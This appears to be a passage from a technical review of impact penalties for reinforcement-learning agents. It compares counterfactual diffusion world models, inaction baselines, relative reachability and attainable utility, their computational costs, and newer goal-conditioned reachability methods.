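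If the designer has a simulator that can produce pairs of outcomes from the same random draws, the model can learn directly from those pairs. Its expected error, measured by squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the difference between distributions), is then at most (1 + log M)/N, where N is the number of pairs and M is the number of candidate models, one of which must be correct. This bound doesn't depend on how complicated the environment's randomness is. An ordinary model's error does, because its predictions can be used to estimate the noise distribution, so it can't be more accurate than the best such estimate.

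Kim and colleagues derive two conditions under which the counterfactual model has the better guarantee. The first is that the visible noise (chance events that can be worked out from what the agent observed) can take many values. For the first step of a run and a million candidate models, about 500 values and 500 pairs are enough. The second is that chance moves the world much further than the action does, by a factor of about 53 with the same numbers. Both conditions compare an upper bound with a worst case, so the advantage may well appear before these thresholds are reached.

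Outside a simulator there are no pairs. For this case Kim and colleagues start from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image over a series of small steps:

1. Train an ordinary diffusion model to generate the next frame from the previous frames and the action.
2. Take a recorded frame and run the generation backwards, with the action that the agent actually took, to find the noise that would have produced it.
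3. Run the generation forwards from that noise with a different action.

The edited frame can be exact even if the original model gets the probabilities of outcomes wrong. If the process is invertible and the model has no other fault, that error cancels between the backward and forward runs. Under a further condition on how the noise acts, other faults cause errors in proportion to their size. If the noise is added to the next state, a model error of at most ε and a reconstruction error of at most ε₀, both measured as distances between states, shift the answer by at most 2ε + ε₀.

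### Bandits and the dinosaur game

Kim and colleagues use the edited runs to separate skill from luck. Their method, REINFORCE Look Back, takes one real run, generates m − 1 alternatives under the same chance events, and makes an action more probable if its run did better than the average of the others. The existing method it modifies makes the same comparison between independent runs, so a good result may come from a lucky draw.

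Sharing the draws reduces the variance of the learning signal if luck that affects all actions alike outweighs luck that favours one action over another. For a group of size m, it is enough for the standard deviation of the shared luck to be at least 1 + √(m + 4) times that of the other kind, or about 3.8 times for a group of four. If chance only decides which of two actions is better, sharing the draws makes the signal noisier.

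The first test is a bandit, a task with a single decision. The agent sees a whole number c from −10 to 10 and picks a number a from the same range. Its reward is σ² − (c − a − u)², where u is random with standard deviation σ, and the best choice is a = c. At σ = 0.1, shared draws and independent runs had the same variance. At σ = 60, shared draws cut the variance by a factor of 45. A counterfactual model trained on 4,096 pairs kept this advantage and biased the signal by only 0.3% of its size. With an ordinary learned model and independent runs, the bias was larger than the signal.

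In a second bandit, up to 60 agents share one reward, so the others' combined choices act as noise for each agent. An ordinary model has to predict those choices, but the counterfactual model can infer their total effect from the observed reward and change only the agent's own contribution. With the learned counterfactual model, the method outperformed the alternatives given the same number of real interactions.

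The third test used Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, in which a dinosaur has to jump over, duck under or ignore randomly generated obstacles. In the original game, jumping works for almost every obstacle, so Kim and colleagues changed the game to prevent this. They trained the diffusion model on 1,000 recorded episodes without any pairs. The results are averages over 15 training runs.

| Training method | Source of the alternative runs | Obstacles hit | Decisions survived |
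|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | none | 7.57% | 72.4 |
| REINFORCE, minus a learned average return | none | 9.53% | 89.7 |
| Independent runs | simulator | 7.31% | 103.6 |
| Independent runs | ordinary learned model | 7.89% | 97.5 |
| Same chance events | simulator | 3.29% | 113.9 |
| Same chance events | learned counterfactual model | 3.77% | 109.0 |

The learned counterfactual model halved the collision rate compared with the ordinary one. Part of that gap probably comes from a few failed training runs, since the ordinary model's collision rate had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across independent runs, compared with about 1 for the counterfactual model. PPO, a widely used algorithm that needs no alternative runs, hit 3.27% of obstacles. The results are therefore better evidence that researchers can build a counterfactual model from ordinary recordings than that an agent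 needs such a model to play well.

### What carries over to a comparison with the noop

Kim and colleagues' model can predict the state that the stepwise baseline needs, though they do not study impact penalties. Suppose the agent took action a in state s and observed s′. It can use the model to predict the outcome of a noop under the same chance events. In the resulting baseline state b, the human stumbles exactly when the real human did. The agent needs no simulator for this, and a partial model is again enough because the alternative is always the noop.

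The results on learning concern only prediction, so they also apply to estimating impact. They are well suited to a setting like a house where people move about while a robot moves one cup. The counterfactual model can keep the people where the robot saw them and return the cup to its original place.

Rare noops remain a problem. Part of the theory assumes that no query is more than κ times as common in use as in training, and the bound on the model's error grows with √(κ/N), where N is the number of training pairs. If noops make up 2% of the training queries and all of the queries in use, κ is at least 50, so the designer needs at least 50 times as many pairs for the same guarantee as when the training queries are distributed as they are in use. With five equally frequent actions, the factor would be at least five. A designer who generates pairs in a simulator can avoid this by always making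 one of the two actions in each pair a noop.

Some of the results don't carry over from policy gradients to a penalty based on outcomes, because the penalty depends on how the chance events really work. The diffusion construction gives exact answers for one account of those events that fits the transition probabilities, but that account may not be the true one. Kim and colleagues also assume that the hidden chance events are independent from step to step. This excludes hidden conditions that persist, such as a resident being tired all day, which they acknowledge could confound the relationship between actions and outcomes.

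Small errors also matter more in a penalty than in policy learning, where they partly average out. An absolute-value penalty would count each vase the model misplaced against the agent. When the dinosaur model ran for eight decisions, 9.9% of its frames had a missing or invented obstacle. Kim and colleagues counted these cases separately because a small obstacle can vanish while the average error per pixel barely changes. Doubling the number of backward and forward steps reduced the share to 3.9% but took nearly twice as long.

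Delayed effects are the hardest to handle because an inaction rollout starts from the present and predicts a future that nobody has observed, so there is no recording to edit. The agent could wait until the episode ends and then edit its real run twice, once with its action followed by noops and once with noops throughout. Both branches would contain the chance events that really occurred. Like any penalty computed at the end of a run, this one would miss harm that occurs afterward, so the agent would still need an ordinary inaction model for that harm.

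### Which way to err

When the model is uncertain, the designer can have the agent treat an unfamiliar action as harmful or as harmless. In ordinary model-based learning, caution often helps. *Neural Motion Simulator* (2025) subtracts reward for actions that lead to states where its model has little data. A simulated running robot's score fell late in training without this penalty but rose above its previous maximum with it. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, for a four-legged robot, a stronger penalty on uncertainty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated performance but lowered the reward the agent could earn in the model.

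The crudest way to make an impact penalty cautious is to add the largest possible error to every action other than the noop. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this error is 0.19 per step, so a robot that walks 15 steps accumulates a penalty of 2.85β before it touches anything. At γ = 0.996, every such action would carry the maximum penalty, and the agent would learn only to stand still.

A better method is to compute the whole penalty under each model that fits the data and use the highest result. Choosing the worst value separately in each branch is too pessimistic. For the pot that was already on the stove, the chance of boiling over is between 0.05 and 0.55. If the robot sweeps the floor, using 0.05 in the baseline branch and 0.55 in the other gives a penalty of 0.5. Any single model gives the same chance in both branches, so the penalty is 0. If the robot put the pot there itself, the highest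 penalty is 0.55, close to the true 0.5, whereas taking the data at face value gives 0.1.

This only works if the uncertainty range is accurate. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that designers usually check uncertainty estimates on data similar to the training data, while the agent seeks out states where the model predicted good results. It recommends rechecking the estimates after each policy change. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes wrong uncertainty estimates from accurate warnings that the planner doesn't use, and cites work in which the estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance.

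A designer can also notice an excessive penalty more easily than a missed effect, because an over-penalised agent stands still. If the model misses a real effect, nothing looks wrong until the vase breaks, and the designer may not notice even then if it breaks out of sight. This is a reason to prefer penalising too much. Another is that an over-penalised agent takes many noops, which provide the data its inaction model lacks. But a designer whose robot won't move is likely to lower β, which weakens the penalty everywhere, including where the model was right. Standing still is also unsafe for an agent that is steering a car.

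It therefore seems best to be cautious where the damage would be permanent and to let the agent learn from mistakes that can be corrected. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, apply such a rule to language models that work with calendars and email. Each tool has a declaration of which items it reads or changes and whether the change can be corrected later. If the analysis can't determine which item a call will affect, it assumes the call could affect any item of that type. The agent may move an event without asking, but it needs the user's confirmation to delete one or send an email. Someone has to write these declarations for each tool, which is practical for an office assistant with 18 tools but much less practical for a kitchen robot.

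## Computational cost compared with relative reachability

An inaction rollout produces the states that the agent compares, and relative reachability turns the difference between two states into a number. An agent can use both, but it then has to do the computation for each.

A designer can save computation by running long rollouts and comparing the resulting states with a distance that is quick to compute, such as how far objects have moved. Another option is to skip the rollouts and compare the states right after the action, using a measure of lost options that is slower to compute. The first design can't distinguish a box stuck in a corner from one that has only been moved, and the second misses a vase that will break at the end of a conveyor belt.

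### Reachability and relative reachability

Let N be the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from state x to state y. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of y from x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where γ_r is a discount factor for reachability alone. If the environment is deterministic and the shortest route takes 5 steps, then R = γ_r⁵, or 0.95 with γ_r = 0.99. If no route exists, N is infinite and R is 0. Reachability also satisfies a one-step equation:

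R(x; y) = γ_r · maxₐ Σ_z p(z | x, a) · R(z; y) for x ≠ y, and R(y; y) = 1

With γ_r = 1, reachability is the agent's best chance of ever arriving at y. Discounted reachability combines delay and risk, so with γ_r = 0.99, a value of 0.05 could mean certain arrival after 298 steps or a 5% chance of arriving immediately.

Relative reachability is the average loss over all |S| states of the environment:

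d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has four states. With γ_r = 1, their reachabilities are as follows:

| From | Both intact | Only vase 1 broken | Only vase 2 broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
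| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent has broken vase 1. If vase 2 is broken in the baseline state, the agent has lost access to one state the baseline could reach, where only vase 2 is broken, and the penalty is 1/4. If both vases are intact in the baseline state, the agent has lost two states and the penalty is 1/2. Discounting leaves the first penalty at 1/4 but changes the second to (1 + γ_r)/4, because one of the two lost states was one step away from the baseline state. Unreachability, the cruder measure from the same experiments, gives 1 in both cases.

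Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but the penalties differ little. Each extra vase doubles the number of states, so breaking the first vase always adds a penalty of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. The penalty for breaking all hundred is just under 1, about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which could correct the imbalance.

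### Learning reachability from observed transitions

The agent in the 2018 experiments began by assuming that it could reach no state from any other. Whenever it moved from s to s′, it looked for pairs of states x and y such that it could get from x to s and from s′ to y. The new transition joins these two routes. Written out, the update is

R(x; y) ← max[R(x; y), R(x; s) · γ_r · R(s′; y)]

If the agent can get from x to s in two steps and from s′ to y in three, observing a transition from s to s′ reveals a six-step route from x to y, with a reachability of 0.94. One transition can improve the reachability estimates for many pairs at once, including pairs far from where the agent is. Q-learning passes information back one step at a time, so it usually needs more experience to learn the same estimates.

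This update assumes a deterministic environment because it treats every observed transition as one the agent can always repeat. Suppose pulling a box out of a corner works once in a hundred attempts and otherwise jams the box permanently. After a single success, the agent sets the undiscounted reachability of the states with a free box to 1, when it should be 0.01. The agent then computes no penalty for pushing the box into the corner.

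Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, prove that rules of this kind converge to the value of the shortest route the agent could take if every random event turned out in its favor. In their example, an action leads with equal probability to a state one step from the goal or to one ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rule gives a value of 0.980, but the true value is 0.938. More data does not close the gap. As a result, an impact penalty can be too low if the agent overestimates what it can still reach from its actual state, or too high if it overestimates what it could have reached from the baseline state.

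The table of reachabilities doesn't identify the baseline state, so Krakovna and colleagues took the outcomes of noops from a perfect model. For the stepwise baseline, an agent could instead store reachability separately for each first action, as a Q-value, and look up the value for the noop. With five actions, this makes the table five times as large. Turner and colleagues represented relative reachability through Q-values in 2019, with one auxiliary reward function per state, although their agent also had a perfect model.

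### Counting the cost

A 10-by-10 board with an agent and one box has 9,900 states. The counts below round this to 10,000 and assume five actions, 30 auxiliary reward functions, and 10 sampled rollouts of 100 steps in each of two branches.

| Cost | Amount | When the agent pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all reachabilities | 100 million entries | once, in learning |
| Relative reachability penalty | 10,000 differences | every training step |
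| Table of auxiliary Q-values | 1.5 million entries | once, in learning |
| Attainable utility penalty | 30 differences | every training step |
| Inaction rollouts | 2,000 simulated steps | every training step |

At four bytes per entry, the reachability table takes 400 megabytes and the auxiliary Q-values take 6 megabytes. Both fit on a laptop. With a second, identical box, the board has 485,100 states. The auxiliary Q-values take about 290 megabytes, but the reachability table has 235 billion entries and takes nearly a terabyte. Because of this growth, Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds. In SafeLife, which has billions of states, the table would need at least 10¹⁸ entries.

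Filling the reachability table also takes a lot of computation. A new transition can affect up to 100 million pairs, and the agent may encounter 50,000 different transitions, so the worst case is 5 trillion checks. Repeated transitions add no checks in a deterministic environment. A designer who already has a complete model can instead search outwards from each state, which takes about 500 million checks. The auxiliary Q-values need 30 small updates per real step, or at most 3.6 million over the 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps that Turner and colleagues used.

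The computation needed for rollouts grows with training time instead of the number of states. At 2,000 simulated steps per real step, training for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps takes 400 million simulated steps. The agent can halve this by reusing the rollouts from its previous state as the baseline branch. In a deterministic environment, it also needs only one rollout per state, which reduces the computation to 100 simulated steps per real step.

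If the agent applies relative reachability to every pair of states in its rollouts, the two amounts of computation multiply, and each real step takes 20 million table lookups. Learning the rollout values from noops avoids the simulation, but relative reachability needs a rollout value for every combination of state and goal, which adds another table of 100 million entries. The 30 auxiliary functions would add only 300,000 entries.

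All of this computation can end with training. An agent that has learned its policy by Q-learning no longer needs to compute the penalty, because its Q-values already include it. A planner, however, has to simulate five branches, or 5,000 steps, before each real step to compare four moves with a noop.

Turner and colleagues argue that attainable utility should scale better because relative reachability covers all pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues do define the measure that way, but the saving comes from using fewer options. An agent that tracked the reachability of 30 states by Q-learning would also need 1.5 million entries.

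### Ways to cut the cost

Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing relative reachability over a set of representative states. Using 100 of them shrinks the table from 100 million entries to 1 million. If the designer picks these states at random, the penalty is still right on average, because the measure discards gains separately for each state before averaging. But a small sample can miss damage. An action that makes half of all states unreachable will go undetected in a random sample of 10 about once in a thousand times, while one that makes 1% unreachable will go undetected in a random sample of 100 37% of the time.

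The choice of goals also depends on what the agent has seen. In the 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the neural network trained on 10 goals at a time from a stored set of 100 states that the agent had encountered. When the agent encountered a state outside the set, that state replaced a random member 1% of the time.

A representative state is of little use if the agent can never return to it exactly. If the room contains a clock showing the date, every past state is unreachable from both the actual state and the baseline state, so the measure finds no loss. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a version of reachability that gives credit for getting close:

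R_δ(x; y) = max_π Σₜ (1 − γ_r) γ_rᵗ · E[exp(−δ(xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the agent's state after t steps from x, and δ measures how different two states are. If δ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, this reduces to ordinary reachability. The designer has to choose δ, which brings back some of the work that a general penalty was meant to avoid. If δ between a state with a broken vase and one with an intact vase is only 0.1, an agent that has broken the vase still gets 90% of the credit for the state in which the vase is intact.

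A single value function that takes the goal as an input can replace the table. The network from 2020 turns the current state into five numbers and the goal into another five, multiplies them pairwise, adds the products and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. For 10,000 states, 100,000 numbers would replace 100 million reachabilities. Training took only 0.2 seconds per episode in the coin worlds, or about five and a half hours for 100,000 episodes. But the network was less accurate than the exact method and left some side effects that the exact method avoided.

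Using fewer auxiliary rewards reduces computation more than any of these, since five were enough in the gridworlds and one in SafeLife. But with so few, the designer's choice of rewards matters more. In 2020, Turner and colleagues also tested a SafeLife agent that needed less computation because it took its auxiliary reward from a random projection of the image instead of a trained encoder. It cut side effects by 48% on boards with cells that spawn life at random, compared with 61% for the full method. On the task of removing red cells, it did no better than an agent without a penalty. In 2019, Turner and colleagues had proposed reusing Q-functions from earlier jobs. A factory robot that has already learned to handle vases and clean floors could use those Q-functions as its auxiliary set without further learning. It would then be sensitive to damage that affects those jobs, but not necessarily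 to other damage.

The agent can also reduce computation by computing the penalty only at random times. In Krakovna and colleagues' future task method, the agent simulates future tasks with probability 1 − γ at each step, and always in the final state. With γ = 0.99, an agent that ran its inaction rollouts on the same schedule would need an average of 20 simulated steps per real step before the end of the episode, instead of 2,000. It would have to multiply each of these penalties by 100 to keep the average penalty the same. This would make the learning signal much noisier, with a standard deviation about ten times the penalty itself, so the agent would need more experience to learn.

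### Newer methods for large state spaces

Learning to reach any state from any other is now its own research area, called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use neural networks to estimate reachability in simulated robots, which have too many states to store in a table.

One group of methods learns distances between states. In a deterministic environment, R(x; y) = γ_r^D, where D is the number of steps on the shortest route from x to y. These distances form a quasimetric, meaning that the distance from x to y may differ from the distance from y to x, but a detour is never shorter than the shortest route. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) describes an earlier method that builds these rules into the network. Training pushes all states as far apart as possible while keeping the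 two ends of every observed transition at most one step apart. With enough data, the learned distances converge to the shortest route lengths.

Yamada and colleagues also use information about what short sequences of actions can achieve. For example, a car can't move sideways in one action, but it can get there by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. Their method largely outperformed earlier distance-based ones on OGBench, a standard set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. However, it assumes deterministic dynamics, and its definition of a quasimetric allows only finite distances, whereas the distance from a broken vase to an intact one is infinite. With discounting, a large finite distance is a good substitute, since 459 steps reduce reachability to 0.01 at γ_r = 0.99. Without discounting, any finite distance would wrongly imply that the agent could mend the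 vase.

A second group combines routes much as the 2018 update did. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of getting from s to g by multiplying the values of getting from s to a midpoint and from there to g. In the ideal case, a goal 1,000 steps away then takes about 10 rounds of updates, compared with 1,000 for one-step updates. Considering every state as a midpoint would favour those whose values the network overestimates, so the method considers only midpoints on the same recorded run. The agent succeeded in 97% of attempts at a long button-pressing puzzle, compared with 19% for an agent trained with one-step updates. This is the strongest evidence that the idea behind the shortest-path update can work outside gridworlds, but the method assumes a deterministic environment.

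Chowdhury and colleagues point out a second problem with the method. If s and g never appear in that order on the same run, the method never updates the value for that pair. An impact penalty depends on such pairs, because no run leads from a broken vase to an intact one. The missing update does no harm in a table that starts at zero, but a neural network gives the pair whatever value it happens to generalize from other pairs.

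Their remedy is to add a one-step target, as in Q-learning, which averages over random outcomes and applies to every pair. For an unreachable goal, each round of updates multiplies the value by the discount factor, so in principle it shrinks to zero, though slowly. Adding the target raised the average success rate from 32.5% to 42.2% in mazes with random teleporters, and from 9.8% to 35.2% on tasks where the agent had to join short recorded runs together.

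Two further papers are relevant to what an impact penalty would need. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) defines its distances for environments with random transitions. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also learns distances that start from a state and an action. An agent could use these distances to compare its action with a noop directly, without a model to predict the baseline state.

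*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) uses learned reachability for exploration, including in gridworlds with one-way passages and traps. The paper proves that a goal the agent cannot reach has a score of zero, but warns that a learned score may still send the agent after such a goal. The agent therefore drops its goal when the score falls below what it was when the goal was selected. In a deterministic environment, such a fall means either that the goal has become unreachable or that the estimate was wrong. An explorer can respond to both in the same way, but an impact penalty should count only the first as damage, since the second is noise.

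These methods avoid the largest computation in relative reachability, the table of all pairs of states. With 30 sampled goals, a goal-conditioned network needs 60 evaluations per real step to compare two states. If the inaction model is also a neural network, 2,000 simulated steps take at least 2,000 evaluations, so comparing lost options becomes the design that needs less computation. It also needs about as much computation per step as 30 auxiliary reward functions, so the argument that attainable utility scales better is much weaker.

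Accuracy is now the harder problem. Yamada, Park, Chowdhury and their colleagues judge their methods by how often the agent reaches its goal, which mainly requires ranking actions correctly. But a penalty is calculated by subtracting one value from another, and if only losses count, random errors create a false penalty. If the error in each difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the false penalty averages 0.02 for a harmless step and 0.30 for a 15-step walk. The penalty for breaking one of the two vases is 0.50. Errors for neighbouring states probably cancel in part, so the real figure for the walk may be lower, but a designer can't work out how much lower from a high success rate on OGBench.
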